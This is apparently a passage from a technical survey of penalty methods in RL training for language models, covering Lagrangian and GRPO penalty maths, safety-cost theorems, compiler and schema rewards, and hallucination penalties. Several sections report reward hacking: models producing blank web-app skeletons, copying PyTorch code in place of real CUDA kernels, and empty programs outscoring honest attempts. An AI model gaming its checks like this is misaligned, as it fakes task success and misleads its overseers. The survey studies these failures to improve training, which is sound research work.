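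The developer also has to rectify the average cost. If the developer instead rectifies each output's cost, A incurs a penalty of $0.9\lambda$ every time and B incurs none. The penalty then has a fixed weight again, and the outputs jump from all A to all B at $\lambda = 0.44$. Peng and colleagues rectified individual costs for a different purpose, to stop very safe responses from offsetting harmful ones. If costs are only 0 or 1 and the limit on each output is 0, rectifying them changes nothing.

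### Augmented, barrier and PID methods

An augmented Lagrangian combines a multiplier with a penalty on the square of the excess. The squared term makes the objective curved, so the best share of A no longer jumps between 0 and 1. In the example, the best share is $0.1 + (0.4 - \lambda)/\rho$, where $\rho$ is the strength of the squared term, provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With $\lambda = 0.3$ and $\rho = 1$, the model gives A 20% of the time. The standard update then adds $\rho$ times the excess of 0.1 to the multiplier, raising it to 0.4, and the model moves to 10% and stays there. The squared term has this smoothing effect in general, but the model converges in one step only because the example is so simple.

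A barrier method adds a term such as $\mu \ln(d - \mathbb{E}[c])$, which falls towards minus infinity as the cost approaches the limit. In the example the best share is $0.1 - \mu/0.4$, or 7.5% at $\mu = 0.01$ and 9.75% at $\mu = 0.001$. The model stays inside the limit but earns less reward. But the logarithm is undefined above the limit, so a developer can't start with a model that violates the rule 30% of the time.

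PID control, a standard engineering technique, sets the multiplier from three quantities: the current excess, the sum of past excesses and the rate at which the excess is changing. The ordinary multiplier uses only the sum, which keeps growing until the violation rate falls below the limit, so the multiplier overshoots. Including the current excess makes the multiplier respond immediately, and including the rate of change lets it decrease while violations are falling. The drawback is that the developer has three settings to tune.

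### How a KL anchor softens the jumps

The KL anchor also smooths the response to the weight. At strength $\beta$, the best policy for a fixed weight is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y) - \lambda c(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

*Certifiable Safe RLHF* analyses sampling with a policy of the same form, which it calls a tilted policy. In the example, this form implies that training multiplies the odds of A over B by $e^{(0.4-\lambda)/\beta}$. If the starting model gives each response half the time, the shares of A are as follows.

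| Weight | No anchor | $\beta = 0.04$ | $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 100% | 92% | 73% |
| 0.40 | any share | 50% | 50% |
| 0.50 | 0% | 7.6% | 27% |
| 0.62 | 0% | 0.4% | 10% |

A fixed weight can now produce a 10% violation rate, but the right value depends on the anchor and the starting model. At $\beta = 0.1$ the weight is 0.62, but it would be 0.84 if the starting model gave A 90% of the time. The rectified penalty likewise needs a weight of at least 0.62 at this $\beta$ to hold the model at 10%, because the anchor also pulls the model towards A. A rectified weight of 0.5 would leave the rate at 27%.

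The anchor removes the cycle for a multiplier. With the same step size of 0.1, and a model that adapts fully at each step, the weight now settles at 0.62 and the model at 10%. The sudden jumps in the example are therefore a worst case, though they return if the anchor is weak.

### When the limit is zero

A strict invariant allows no violations, so the cost limit is $d = 0$. This removes most of the differences between the methods. If costs are 0 or 1, the average can't be below zero, so no policy keeps its cost strictly under the limit and Slater's condition fails. The basic multiplier update can then only raise the weight or leave it unchanged. Violations never disappear entirely, so the weight keeps rising throughout training.

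The rectified penalty becomes an ordinary one in this case, because the whole average cost is excess, and a fixed weight is enough. If task rewards lie between 0 and 1, any weight above 1 makes every clean output score higher than every violating one. An empty function therefore also scores higher than a useful one with a violation.

A developer could instead set a small positive limit, such as 0.1%, which lets the multiplier fall again. But at that rate a batch of 1,000 outputs often contains no violation, so changes in the multiplier would mostly be due to chance.

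### How GRPO distorts the weight

GRPO divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which can undo the developer's choice of weight. Suppose a group contains one A and three Bs. With $\lambda = 0$, A scores 1 and each B scores 0.6, so A's advantage is +1.73. With $\lambda = 0.39$, A leads by only 0.01, but its advantage is still +1.73 after dividing by the standard deviation. At $\lambda = 0.41$ it is −1.73. The update therefore changes direction when the weight crosses 0.4, but its size stays the same however close the two scores are.

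Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization*, identify a further problem when there are several rules. All the penalties share one standard deviation, so raising one weight changes the effect of the others. For example, take four functions with these results:

| Function | Reward | Banned import | Syntax error | Score, both weights 0.5 | Score, import weight 2 |
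|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | no | no | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | yes | no | 0.5 | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | no | no | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | no | yes | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Functions 3 and 4 differ only in the syntax error, and their scores differ by 0.5 in both columns. But raising the import weight shrinks the gap between their normalised advantages from 0.89 to 0.68, which weakens the penalty for syntax errors by about a quarter.

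To fix this, Girgis and colleagues standardise the reward and each cost separately before applying the weights. The syntax error then produces a gap of 1.15 whatever the import weight. In the group with one A and three Bs, A's combined advantage becomes $1.73(1 - \lambda)$, which passes smoothly through zero.

However, it reaches zero at $\lambda = 1$ instead of 0.4, because standardising discards the sizes of the reward gap (0.4) and the cost gap (1). Girgis and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't preserve the original objective exactly. A multiplier can adapt to the new scale because it responds to the measured violation rate, but a fixed weight calculated from the rewards would be wrong. Their method also rescales the weights for the reward and all the constraints to sum to one, which prevents any weight from growing without limit.

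They tested the method in a small grid world, on a driving benchmark and on mathematical reasoning. In the grid world, an agent had to reach a goal while limiting both contact with lava and low battery to at most 1%. Separate standardisation made learning more stable there. Across the three settings, they report better adherence to the constraints and equal or better task performance.

### What the theorem in Certifiable Safe RLHF guarantees

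*Certifiable Safe RLHF* replaces the multiplier of Safe RLHF with a rectified penalty that has a fixed weight $\lambda$. Its main theorem assumes that rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, and compares a policy $\hat\pi$ optimal for the penalised objective with a policy $\pi^*$ optimal for the constrained problem. According to the theorem, $\hat\pi$ earns at least as much reward as $\pi^*$, and if $\lambda \ge R/\varepsilon$, the average cost of $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit by at most $\varepsilon$.

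The argument is short. Let $v$ be the amount by which $\hat\pi$ exceeds the limit, and write $J_r$ for average reward. The policy $\pi^*$ satisfies the limit, so it pays no penalty. Since $\hat\pi$ is the best policy for the penalised objective,

$$J_r(\hat\pi) - \lambda v \ge J_r(\pi^*)$$

The penalty $\lambda v$ is never negative, so $\hat\pi$ has at least as much reward as $\pi^*$. Rearranging gives

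$$v \le \frac{J_r(\hat\pi) - J_r(\pi^*)}{\lambda} \le \frac{2R}{\lambda}$$

because two averages between $-R$ and $R$ can differ by as much as $2R$. An excess of at most $\varepsilon$ therefore needs $\lambda \ge 2R/\varepsilon$, which is twice the value in the theorem. The published proof assumes at one step that the constrained policy's reward is at least zero. That holds if rewards run from 0 to $R$, but not under the stated assumption.

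A variation on the example shows that the factor of two matters. Let A have a reward of 1 and B a reward of −1, with the same limit of 10%, and take $\varepsilon = 0.8$. The theorem gives $\lambda = 1/0.8 = 1.25$. At that weight, always giving A scores $1 - 1.25 \times 0.9 = -0.125$, while giving it 10% of the time scores −0.8, so the model always gives A. It exceeds the limit by 0.9, more than the guaranteed maximum of 0.8. Doubling the weight to $\lambda = 2.5$ keeps the model at 10%. The correction is easy and doesn't affect the method.

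The bound is also loose. In the original example, where rewards differ by 0.4, it requires a weight of 4 to keep the excess below 0.1, though any weight above 0.4 eliminates the excess. The paper's experiments used a weight of 20 that was not calculated from $R$. Their settings list a clipping range of 50 for scores. If rewards varied that much, the corrected bound would allow an excess of 5, which would not restrict a cost between 0 and 1.

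The theorem limits only the average cost, despite the word "certifiable". The paper acknowledges this and adds that enforcing the limit on every sample would make the optimisation brittle. The theorem also assumes that training finds the best possible policy, and its limit applies to cost as measured by the learned cost model, including any errors that model makes.

The paper's settings list the threshold as −0.4 or −0.5, but the cost model's outputs lie between 0 and 1. If those values are meant literally, no model could meet the limit, so the penalty would never switch off and would amount to a fixed weight of 20. The paper may instead follow Safe RLHF's sign convention, which would make the limit 0.4 or 0.5. But then the penalty would switch off while the average predicted chance of harm was still 40% or 50%, which is hard to reconcile with the much safer responses in the paper's tests.

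### Was it the penalty or the checker?

Human judges compared the model with Safe RLHF on 1,172 of the paper's own test prompts, which included jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safety training). For harmlessness, they preferred the model's response 677 times, preferred Safe RLHF's 455 times and called 40 ties. With a tie counted as half a win, the model's win rate was 0.595 for harmlessness and 0.544 for helpfulness. Against SACPO, a method that aligns a model in steps using preference pairs, its harmlessness win rate was only 0.519, so it has a clear safety advantage over Safe RLHF but not over SACPO.

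The new system also had a different cost model. Safe RLHF's cost model learns partly from comparisons between responses, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* argues that this can push a harmless response above zero because it is slightly worse than another harmless one. Five responses to a prompt provide ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The replacement is a classifier that learns from safe and unsafe labels alone. The authors trained it on Safe RLHF's data and tested both models on the same 1,000 examples:

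| Cost model | Safe responses marked unsafe | Unsafe responses marked safe |
|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | 422 of 466 | 0 of 534 |
| *Certifiable Safe RLHF* | 22 of 466 | 8 of 534 |

Training with a checker that rejects nine in ten safe responses does little to favor them over harmful ones. However, these figures put the overall accuracy of Safe RLHF's cost model at 58%, whereas Dai and colleagues reported between 85% and 96% on their own test data. The two groups may have used different versions or cut-offs, so the size of the improvement needs independent confirmation.

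In an ablation to separate the effects of the two changes, the researchers trained a model with each combination of cost model and penalty. They had people judge one response to each of 200 prompts from JailbreakBench, a public benchmark. WildGuard, a safety classifier from another group, classified the same responses.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe (people) | Safe and helpful (people) | Safe (WildGuard) |
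|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Multiplier | 57.0% | 47.0% | 53.0% |
| Safe RLHF | Rectified | 67.5% | 62.5% | 63.5% |
| New | Multiplier | 71.0% | 64.5% | 68.0% |
| New | Rectified | 91.5% | 85.5% | 93.5% |

Changing the penalty alone added 10.5 percentage points to the share of responses that people judged safe, and changing the cost model alone added 14. Changing both added 34.5, more than the two separate gains combined. On the paper's own prompts, 64.0% of responses were safe with neither change, 70.3% with the new penalty, 75.3% with the new cost model and 93.6% with both. The better cost model therefore seems to have contributed at least as much as the new penalty, and each worked better with the other.

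With only 200 prompts, the gain from the penalty alone could be anywhere from about 1 to 20 points given sampling error, before allowing for differences between training runs. The gain may also come from a heavier weight instead of the rectified form. The ablation doesn't report the multiplier's value, and the fixed weight of 20 may have been well above it. Isolating the effect of the form would require comparing a rectified and an ordinary penalty at the same weight.

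### Testing the limit before release

None of these methods tells a developer whether the finished model meets the limit. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, add a test for this. They set aside some prompts before training. During training they enforce a stricter limit, on the average cost plus a margin for uncertainty, so that the model is more likely to pass later. They then measure costs on the held-out prompts and calculate an upper confidence bound:

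$$U = \bar{c} + t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{m}}$$

Here $\bar{c}$ is the average cost over $m$ responses, $s$ is the standard deviation and $t$ comes from Student's t-distribution. If $U$ is within the limit, the procedure returns the model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the developer can fall back on the earlier model.

With a violation limit of 10%, 1,000 test responses and 95% confidence, a model with 85 violations would pass and one with 86 would fail. The test guarantees that the procedure returns a model over the limit no more than 5% of the time, however the developer set the penalty weight. The guarantee applies only to prompts like those in the test, and it weakens if the developer retrains after a failure and tests again on the same prompts.

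Chittepu and colleagues applied the method to three models of 1.5 to 3 billion parameters and report that it returned safe models with high probability. However, their cost model learned only from comparisons between responses. Adding the same amount to every cost leaves these comparisons unchanged, so the data does not determine which score marks the boundary of safety. A parser or another yes-or-no checker avoids this problem.

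The t-test is unreliable when violations are rare. If none of the 1,000 responses violates the rule, the standard deviation is zero and so is the upper bound, yet a model with a true violation rate of 0.3% would produce such a sample about 5% of the time. Chittepu and colleagues note that the t-test is only approximate for data that are not normally distributed, and offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative. For the same sample, it gives an upper bound of 3.9%, which is valid but very conservative. When every cost is 0 or 1, an exact binomial calculation is possible and gives a bound of 0.3%.

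## Does penalising invalid syntax work?

Penalising invalid syntax usually raises the share of valid outputs, in some experiments by more than 40 percentage points. Gains in task success are smaller and less consistent, and a model rewarded only for validity can learn to write programs that compile but do nothing. Syntax is still well suited to training penalties, because a checker can test it exactly.

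### The reward ladder

A reward for passing tests seldom gives any signal on hard problems, and *Process-Supervised Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2025) lists this sparsity among the difficulties that training on compiler feedback still faces. A common response is a ladder of rewards that charges a program less the further it gets. Le, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CodeRL*, used these values:

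| Outcome | Reward |
|---|---|
| Does not compile | −1.0 |
| Compiles but crashes | −0.6 |
| Runs but fails a test | −0.3 |
| Passes every test | +1.0 |

The training used CodeT5, a model with 770 million parameters, and APPS, a set of 10,000 programming problems, half of them reserved for testing. The model first learned from reference solutions. Training then gave equal weight to the ordinary loss on those solutions and a reinforcement learning loss on sampled programs. The trainer subtracted a baseline from each sampled program's reward. This baseline was the reward of the program that the model writes when it always picks its most probable next token. A second network predicted which of the four outcomes a program would have, and the trainer used its predictions to spread the result over individual tokens.

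With one program per problem, the model solved 110 test problems (2.20%), up from 100 (2.00%). The gain came from medium-difficulty problems, while success on the easiest ones fell from 6.6% to 6.2%. Further training on reference solutions alone lowered the overall figure to 1.50%, and reinforcement learning alone lowered it to 1.64%, so reinforcement learning helped only when combined with training on reference solutions.

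The penalties also depended on the baseline, without which success fell to 1.36%. Nearly every sampled program then had a negative reward, so training discouraged even those that were better than the model's usual attempt. With the full method, programs compiled more often but also crashed more often, which suggests that some compile errors had only been replaced by crashes.

Later systems reused the same four values. *Execution-based Code Generation using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Shojaee, Jain and colleagues, 2023) and *Multi-Programming Language Sandbox for LLMs* (2024) both combine them with PPO and a KL anchor.

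*Compilable Neural Code Generation with Compiler Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2022) reports the largest early gains in compilation. Compared with CodeGPT, an earlier model, its system raised the share of programs that compile from 44.2% to 89.2% in code completion and from 70.3% to 96.2% in writing code from a description. However, the system combines a reinforcement learning stage with ordinary fine-tuning and a stage that learns to tell compilable programs from the rest, so the comparison doesn't show how much the reward contributed. The compile rate also doesn't measure whether the programs did their job.

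### When an empty program beats an honest attempt

An empty function compiles, runs and fails its tests, so it earns −0.3 every time on this ladder. Suppose that an honest attempt at the same problem passes 10% of the time, fails a test 40% of the time, crashes 20% of the time and does not compile 30% of the time. Its expected reward is

$$0.1(1.0) + 0.4(-0.3) + 0.2(-0.6) + 0.3(-1.0) = -0.44$$

The empty function scores better by 0.14. In general, an honest attempt comes out ahead only if

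$$1.3\,p > 0.7\,c + 0.3\,e$$

where $p$ is the chance of passing, $c$ the chance of a compile error and $e$ the chance of a crash. With the error rates above, $p$ has to exceed 20.8%. At a pass rate of 2%, which is about what CodeT5 managed on APPS, honest attempts win only if fewer than 3.7% of them fail to compile, even if none of them crash.

Training on APPS doesn't seem to have produced empty programs. A shift towards them would have increased the share of programs that run but fail a test, and Le and colleagues report that this share fell. The loss on reference solutions probably helped, because it kept training the model to write complete programs.

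The incentive is stronger when there are no tests. In that case, Shojaee and colleagues give a program +1 if it compiles and −1 if it doesn't, then add two scores, each between 0 and 1, for overlap with the structure of a reference program. Before the KL term, a faithful translation with one missing bracket can therefore score at most 1, while a trivial program that compiles scores at least 1.

One fix is to reward validity only slightly. If passing the tests earns 1 and compiling earns 0.1, the empty function gets 0.1, while the honest attempt from the example averages 0.17 (0.10 from passing and 0.07 from compiling). The honest attempt scores higher on average whenever its pass rate is above 3%. But under GRPO, shrinking the compile reward makes no difference in any group where nothing passes, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If one empty function compiles and three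 honest attempts don't, the empty function gets an advantage of +1.73 whether compiling earns 0.1 or 1.

### Blank pages and copied kernels

Yang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) observed this kind of failure in *BoT-GRPO*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a three-billion-parameter model, to write small web apps in React, a JavaScript library. In one run, the reward came only from the compiler and a linter, a program that flags suspicious code. An app received a large compiler penalty if it failed to build or display, and linter penalties of 0.5 for a fatal error, 0.1 for an ordinary error and 0.02 for a warning.

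The compile rate on new prompts rose to about 74%, but the apps displayed blank pages. The model had learned to write a header and a few labelled input fields, followed by repeated or placeholder text. A short skeleton contains little code for a linter to flag, and neither tool checked whether the app did what the user asked for.

To fix this, Yang and colleagues added a language model that read the code and rated it from 0 to 10 on whether it was valid, did the task and would look as intended. Quality then improved along with the compile rate. A second judge, which looked at a screenshot, improved results further, but training didn't depend on it. Each judge requires a model call for every sampled program, while the compiler and linter use almost no compute.

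The same experiments also tested a penalty aimed at the faulty line. It applies in full to the line that the compiler flags, and at 75%, 50% and 25% to lines one, two and three away. With it, the compile rate passed 80% by step 40. Plain GRPO, which had the same judges and the same overall scores, stayed near zero until step 75 and approached 80% around step 90. A vision model preferred the pages from the line-level method in 62% to 90% of comparisons with plain GRPO, depending on the stage of training. Most settings had only one training run, and Yang and colleagues advise reading the speed-ups as upper bounds.

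A model can also exploit a reward for correct results. *Kevin* (2025) describes training models to replace code from the machine learning library PyTorch with fast CUDA kernels, which are programs for graphics processors. A model with seven billion parameters often copied the PyTorch code it was supposed to replace, or wrapped it in an error handler. The results were correct because PyTorch still computed them.

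*Kevin* attributes this to tasks that are too hard for the model. If all the genuine kernels fail, the copied one is the only output with a positive reward, and in a group of eight it would get an advantage of +2.65. The researchers switched to a more capable 32-billion-parameter model, which reduced the problem but did not eliminate it. On some tasks, the larger model rewrote only the easy operations and left the compute-heavy ones in PyTorch. The researchers then added a stricter check that gave zero reward to any response that used PyTorch's functional operators.

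*ANCORA* (2026) removes partial credit. It covers tasks where few outputs are valid, such as formal specifications that must compile. Credit for outputs that were syntactically valid but wrong added noise and harmed training, so the final reward was 1 for a verified answer and 0 for anything else. Trivial valid outputs then earn nothing, but rewards become sparse again, which is the problem ladders are meant to solve. In the paper's analysis, at most about 3% of groups provide any learning signal.

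Other recent designs still reward intermediate steps such as compiling, but make them secondary to the task. *RLPF* (2026) rewards compilation, execution and correctness first, and only then ranks the correct programs by speed. *Reinforcement Learning from Compiler and Language Server Feedback* (2025) proposes adding to a coding agent's task reward a credit for each compiler diagnostic it resolves. The agent loses that credit if it reintroduces the problem, so it can't gain by breaking and repairing the same line. It could still earn the credit by deleting the faulty code, which only the task reward would discourage.

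### JSON under a schema

JSON is a text format for structured data, and a schema specifies which fields a JSON document must contain and what values they may take. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Generate Structured Output with Schema Reinforcement Learning*, collected about 40,000 schemas and set aside 3,746 for testing. They had trouble producing enough valid examples of complex schemas for supervised fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because it needs only a validator.

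A single misplaced comma makes a whole document invalid, so training rewarded partial validity. The validator scored each output by the proportion of its tokens that were correct, and training combined this with the score of a learned reward model. The validator ignored the comments that the models wrote about the structure before filling in each field. The table shows the share of test outputs that passed all the checks, which included parsing, following the instructions in the field descriptions and handling special characters correctly.

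| Model | Before | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.5% | 60.6% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 28.5% | 56.5% | 72.5% |

The graded reward accounts for only part of the gain. In shorter runs with the smaller model, an all-or-nothing reward raised the score from 28.5% to 31.2%, and the graded reward raised it to 35.6%. Combining the all-or-nothing reward with the comments gave 44.9%, so planning the structure helped more than a finer penalty did.

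Task success followed validity only loosely. On school maths problems whose answers had to fit a schema, accuracy fell from 95.9% to 90.9% for the larger model and rose from 81.0% to 84.2% for the smaller one. On a public test of tool calling, the larger model's score rose from 24.1% to 70.1%, compared with 52.7% after supervised fine-tuning. Part of that gain came from learning the JSON format used in this evaluation, since the untrained model scored 53.6% in the test's official format. The smaller model's score rose from 35.7% to 57.0%, but supervised fine-tuning raised it to 64.1%, even though the fine-tuned model had produced valid JSON less often.

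Other methods differ mainly in how they weigh validity against content. *RL-Struct* (2025) gives a reward of 1.0 if the output parses, and it weights validity and structure above content so that the model learns syntax first. If only parsing were rewarded, an empty pair of braces would earn the full reward, so such a method depends on its structure term to require the right fields.

*Think Inside the JSON* (2025) describes a version of GRPO that adds up several rewards for each output and then uses only the ranking of the totals. An output's advantage is the share of the other outputs in its group that scored lower. If four programs each received a different one of the four reward levels in *CodeRL*, their advantages from worst to best would be 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, regardless of the gaps between the levels. Ordinary GRPO would give them −1.03, −0.50, −0.10 and +1.63. With ranks, the size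 of a penalty matters only if it changes the order, and training does not directly lower the probability of the worst output.

How training divides credit among tokens also affects validity. *DACA-GRPO* (2026) tests this on diffusion language models, which fill in a text over several passes instead of writing it from left to right. Better credit assignment raised the share of outputs that matched their schema by about four to six percentage points across three reinforcement learning methods, from 63–73% to 67–78%.

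### Tool calls and answer tags

A tool call is a structured message in which a model names a program to run and supplies its arguments. *ToolSample* (2025) describes a typical reward, which gives 1 point for correct format and between −3 and 3 points for the correctness of the tool, parameter names and values. A perfect call scores 4, a well-formed but completely wrong call scores −2, and a malformed call with nothing right scores −3. Format therefore accounts for one of the seven points between the worst and best scores.

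The clearest test of a format reward is in *Agent World Model* (2026), which trained agents with and without one. With the reward, the rate of format errors quickly fell to a low level. Without it, the rate was still above 20% after 50 training steps, and the share of tasks completed levelled off below 40%. The reward also cut the average time per attempt by about 27%. Here validity and task success improved together, probably because a malformed call does nothing and wastes one of the agent's turns.

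How training combines the format and correctness rewards can determine whether the model learns the format at all. *GDPO* (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters on a format reward and a correctness reward between −3 and 3. Standardising the two separately, much as Girgis and colleagues did with rewards and costs, produced better format and more accurate calls than standard GRPO. A version of GRPO that didn't divide by the standard deviation learned correctness equally well but failed to converge on the format reward, probably because correctness can vary by six points within a group and so dominates the updates without the division.

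Some of the latest designs keep the format term small. *MATCH* (2026) gives the tag structure a small weight, applies a fixed penalty if a required tool call is missing, and gives no credit for arguments attached to the wrong tool. *ToolSciVer* (2026), which trains models to check scientific claims using visual tools, caps the penalty for malformed or failed tool use at 1.5 and multiplies it by 0.1, so an output can lose at most 0.15 this way.

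Similar rules apply to the tags that reasoning models use to mark their steps and final answer. In experiments on competition maths, Yang and colleagues gave a reward of 3.0 for a correct answer and 0.2 for perfect tags, and subtracted 1.0 for mismatched tags. Leaving aside a smaller score for individual steps, a correct answer with mismatched tags scores 2.0 and a wrong answer with perfect tags scores 0.2, so good formatting can't make up for a wrong answer. However, in a group where every answer is wrong, the tag and step scores still determine which outputs training favours.

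### Comparison with constrained decoding

Some outputs remain invalid even after successful training. Lu and colleagues' larger model satisfied 90.5% of complex schemas, and the better methods in Yang and colleagues' comparison levelled off at compile rates of 88% to 94%. Constrained decoding would eliminate violations of any rule its grammar can express, but only while it is in use, because it doesn't change the weights.

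Blocking can also damage the meaning. *GrammarRL* gives the example of a model whose most likely next words are "great" and "huge", neither of which the grammar allows. The model picks "real" from the remaining words and ends up with "real disaster" when the right output was "major success". Each token is valid, but the decoder chose it without accounting for the words that would follow.

*GrammarRL* tests whether training can repair this. All its sampled outputs obey the grammar, so there are no violations to penalise. Its reward instead combines how probable the output is given the input with how well the input could be reconstructed from the output, both calculated by a frozen copy of the original model. Models with one to eight billion parameters translated English into sign-language glosses, classified scientific texts and extracted names. Training improved scores by 9.8 points on average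 over constrained decoding alone, without adding computation when the model is in use.

Training on either part of the reward alone could make the model worse than not training it at all. Rewarding only probability favours generic outputs that lose information from the input, which is another form of trivial valid output. On two of the three tasks, the trained models also matched or beat beam search, which tracks several candidate outputs at once.

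These results show that training can improve what a model writes under a grammar, but not whether a penalty for invalid syntax would do so. *GrammarRL* suggests that contrasting valid with invalid outputs gives a weak signal when most samples are invalid, but all its main comparisons keep the grammar on. Lu and colleagues use a validity reward but report no results for constrained decoding.

A direct test would compare the penalty, constrained decoding and both together on one model, measuring validity and task success. The closest experiments are much narrower. In Kim's artificial language, blocking forbidden names made the built-in penalty on them unnecessary and even slightly harmful. In Ahmed and colleagues' work on toxic words, a penalty and a ban together did a little better than either alone. For a developer who can run a constrained decoder, a syntax penalty is therefore worth adding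 only if it improves the meaning of the outputs, which is untested. The case for a penalty is stronger where constrained decoding is impractical, for instance when a program has to pass a compiler's type checks but the decoder can enforce only the grammar.

### What "valid" leaves out

A valid output can still be wrong. In one of Lu and colleagues' tests, the correct output contains a particular phrase in base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. An ordinary schema would accept any string in that field, so they had to add a rule that checked for the correct one. Few real schemas include such a rule, because the developer usually doesn't know the correct value in advance.

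Training a model to write valid tool calls can also make it call tools when it shouldn't. The tool-calling test includes requests that none of the available tools can handle. Before training, the smaller Llama model correctly made no call in 73.3% of these cases, partly because it often failed to produce a valid call. After reinforcement learning, this fell to 45.0%. The larger model improved slightly with reinforcement learning, from 60.1% to 65.7%, but fell to 25.5% after supervised fine-tuning.

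Valid syntax doesn't make a program safe. Le and colleagues warn that models trained on public code may reproduce its security flaws, and they recommend that qualified developers check the output. A compiler-based ladder adds no penalty for these flaws. Better syntax can even increase the danger, because a harmful program has to compile before it can do damage. Preventing harmful programs requires a separate penalty, like the one for banned imports.

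## Does penalising hallucination work?

Penalising wrong answers can reduce them by more than half on short factual questions, mainly because the model learns to say "I don't know". In long answers, training has cut unsupported claims by half or more, but the average answer still contains several. The results also depend on the checker, because a model can learn to satisfy it with answers that are shorter, vaguer or beside the point.

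### When it pays to answer

Kalai and colleagues compare a model whose answers are graded only as right or wrong to a student who guesses in an exam because a blank answer earns nothing. Some exams discourage guessing by subtracting marks for wrong answers, as several Indian entrance exams do and the American SAT once did.

The same remedy works as a training reward. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $\lambda$. If the model has a chance $q$ of being right, its expected reward for answering is

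$$q - \lambda(1-q) = (1+\lambda)q - \lambda$$

Abstaining earns 0, so answering pays only if

$$q > \frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

| Penalty for a wrong answer | Answering pays above |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4.5 | 82% |
| 9 | 90% |

With a penalty of 1, a birthday guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has an expected reward of −0.99. The value 4.5 comes from *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), which studies how such penalties can drive a model to refuse nearly everything.

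Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the threshold $t$ in the question and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for an error. (They list a penalty of 2 for a threshold of 75%, but their formula gives 3.) They propose this mainly for benchmarks, so that developers who tune for high scores no longer have a reason to reward guessing.

The threshold assumes that the model can tell how likely it is to be right and that training finds the best policy. He, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* that a model meeting both conditions would be right at least $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ of the time when it answers, because it would skip any question where its chance of being right was lower. A simple test of a real model is therefore whether, after training with a penalty of 1, at least half of the answers it chooses to give are right.

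### TruthRL

Wei and colleagues used a penalty of 1 in TruthRL. They prompted the model to reason step by step and to answer "I don't know" if it was uncertain. Another language model graded each response against a reference answer.

GRPO compares the responses in a group, so the same abstention can gain or lose probability depending on the other responses. For a group of four with one abstention, the advantages are as follows.

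| Other three responses | Advantage of "I don't know" |
|---|---|
| All wrong | +1.73 |
| One right, two wrong | +0.30 |
| Two right, one wrong | −0.30 |
| All right | −1.73 |

Training therefore favours abstention on questions that the model usually gets wrong and discourages it on those it usually gets right. Wei and colleagues saw this during training, as abstentions became more common in groups with no right answer and less common in groups with at least one.

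They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on questions from CRAG and tested them on CRAG, Natural Questions, HotpotQA and MuSiQue. The table gives the average share of wrong and right answers across all four question sets. The remaining responses are abstentions.

| Model | Documents | Untrained (wrong / right) | Rewarded for correctness only | TruthRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | No | 53.1% / 32.1% | 63.3% / 36.7% | 20.5% / 31.0% |
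| Llama | Yes | 54.1% / 37.7% | 47.7% / 52.2% | 18.8% / 44.4% |
| Qwen | No | 61.4% / 22.7% | 70.6% / 28.6% | 12.9% / 18.6% |
| Qwen | Yes | 46.5% / 38.6% | 50.1% / 47.9% | 14.6% / 37.6% |

Without documents, Llama's rate of right answers was 5.7 percentage points lower when trained with TruthRL than when rewarded for correctness alone, but its rate of wrong answers was 42.8 points lower. When the TruthRL-trained Llama answered, it was right 60% of the time, up from 38% before training. Qwen's accuracy when it answered rose from 27% to 59%. Both models therefore pass the 50% test on average. With documents, Llama also answered more questions correctly than before training, so TruthRL did more than replace errors with abstentions.

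MuSiQue is the hardest of the four sets because its questions require combining several facts. After training, Qwen without documents answered 3.6% of them correctly and 5.3% wrongly, and abstained on the other 91.1%. Before training, it answered 76.7% wrongly, so the change greatly helps users who would have believed those errors. But only 40% of the trained model's answers were right, and answering gives more reward than abstaining only when accuracy is above 50%. The model would therefore have received slightly more reward by abstaining every time. The model rewarded for correctness alone got 13.2% right, nearly four times as many, and 84.8% wrong.

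TruthRL did better on questions that offer a choice, such as which of two things is larger. On CRAG questions of this kind, right answers rose from 49.5% to 68.9% and wrong answers fell from 39.8% to 16.5%, while abstentions rose by only about four percentage points.

The results don't seem to depend on the choice of grader. When three different language models graded Llama's answers on CRAG with documents, the rate of wrong answers ranged from 18.2% to 20.2%. The benefit was smaller for larger models, which made fewer errors to begin with. On CRAG with documents, TruthRL reduced wrong answers from 45.1% to 21.5% for a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, and from 27.1% to 18.2% for a Qwen model with 32 billion.

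### One model, several thresholds

A hospital and a quiz app need different thresholds, and with a fixed penalty each would need its own model. Explicit Risk Thresholding, an earlier method, was meant to make one model work at different thresholds. The threshold was put in the prompt and varied during training, which used GRPO with the matching penalty. But the model's error rate stayed about the same whatever the threshold in the prompt.

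He and colleagues trace this partly to GRPO's division by the standard deviation. As with the small reward for compiling, the division cancels the size of a penalty in any group with only two different rewards, so three wrong answers and one abstention produce the same advantages at a penalty of 1 as at 9. The size of the penalty matters only in groups that contain right answers, wrong answers and abstentions, which He and colleagues found were rare and became rarer during training. Raising $\lambda$ under ordinary GRPO may therefore have little effect.

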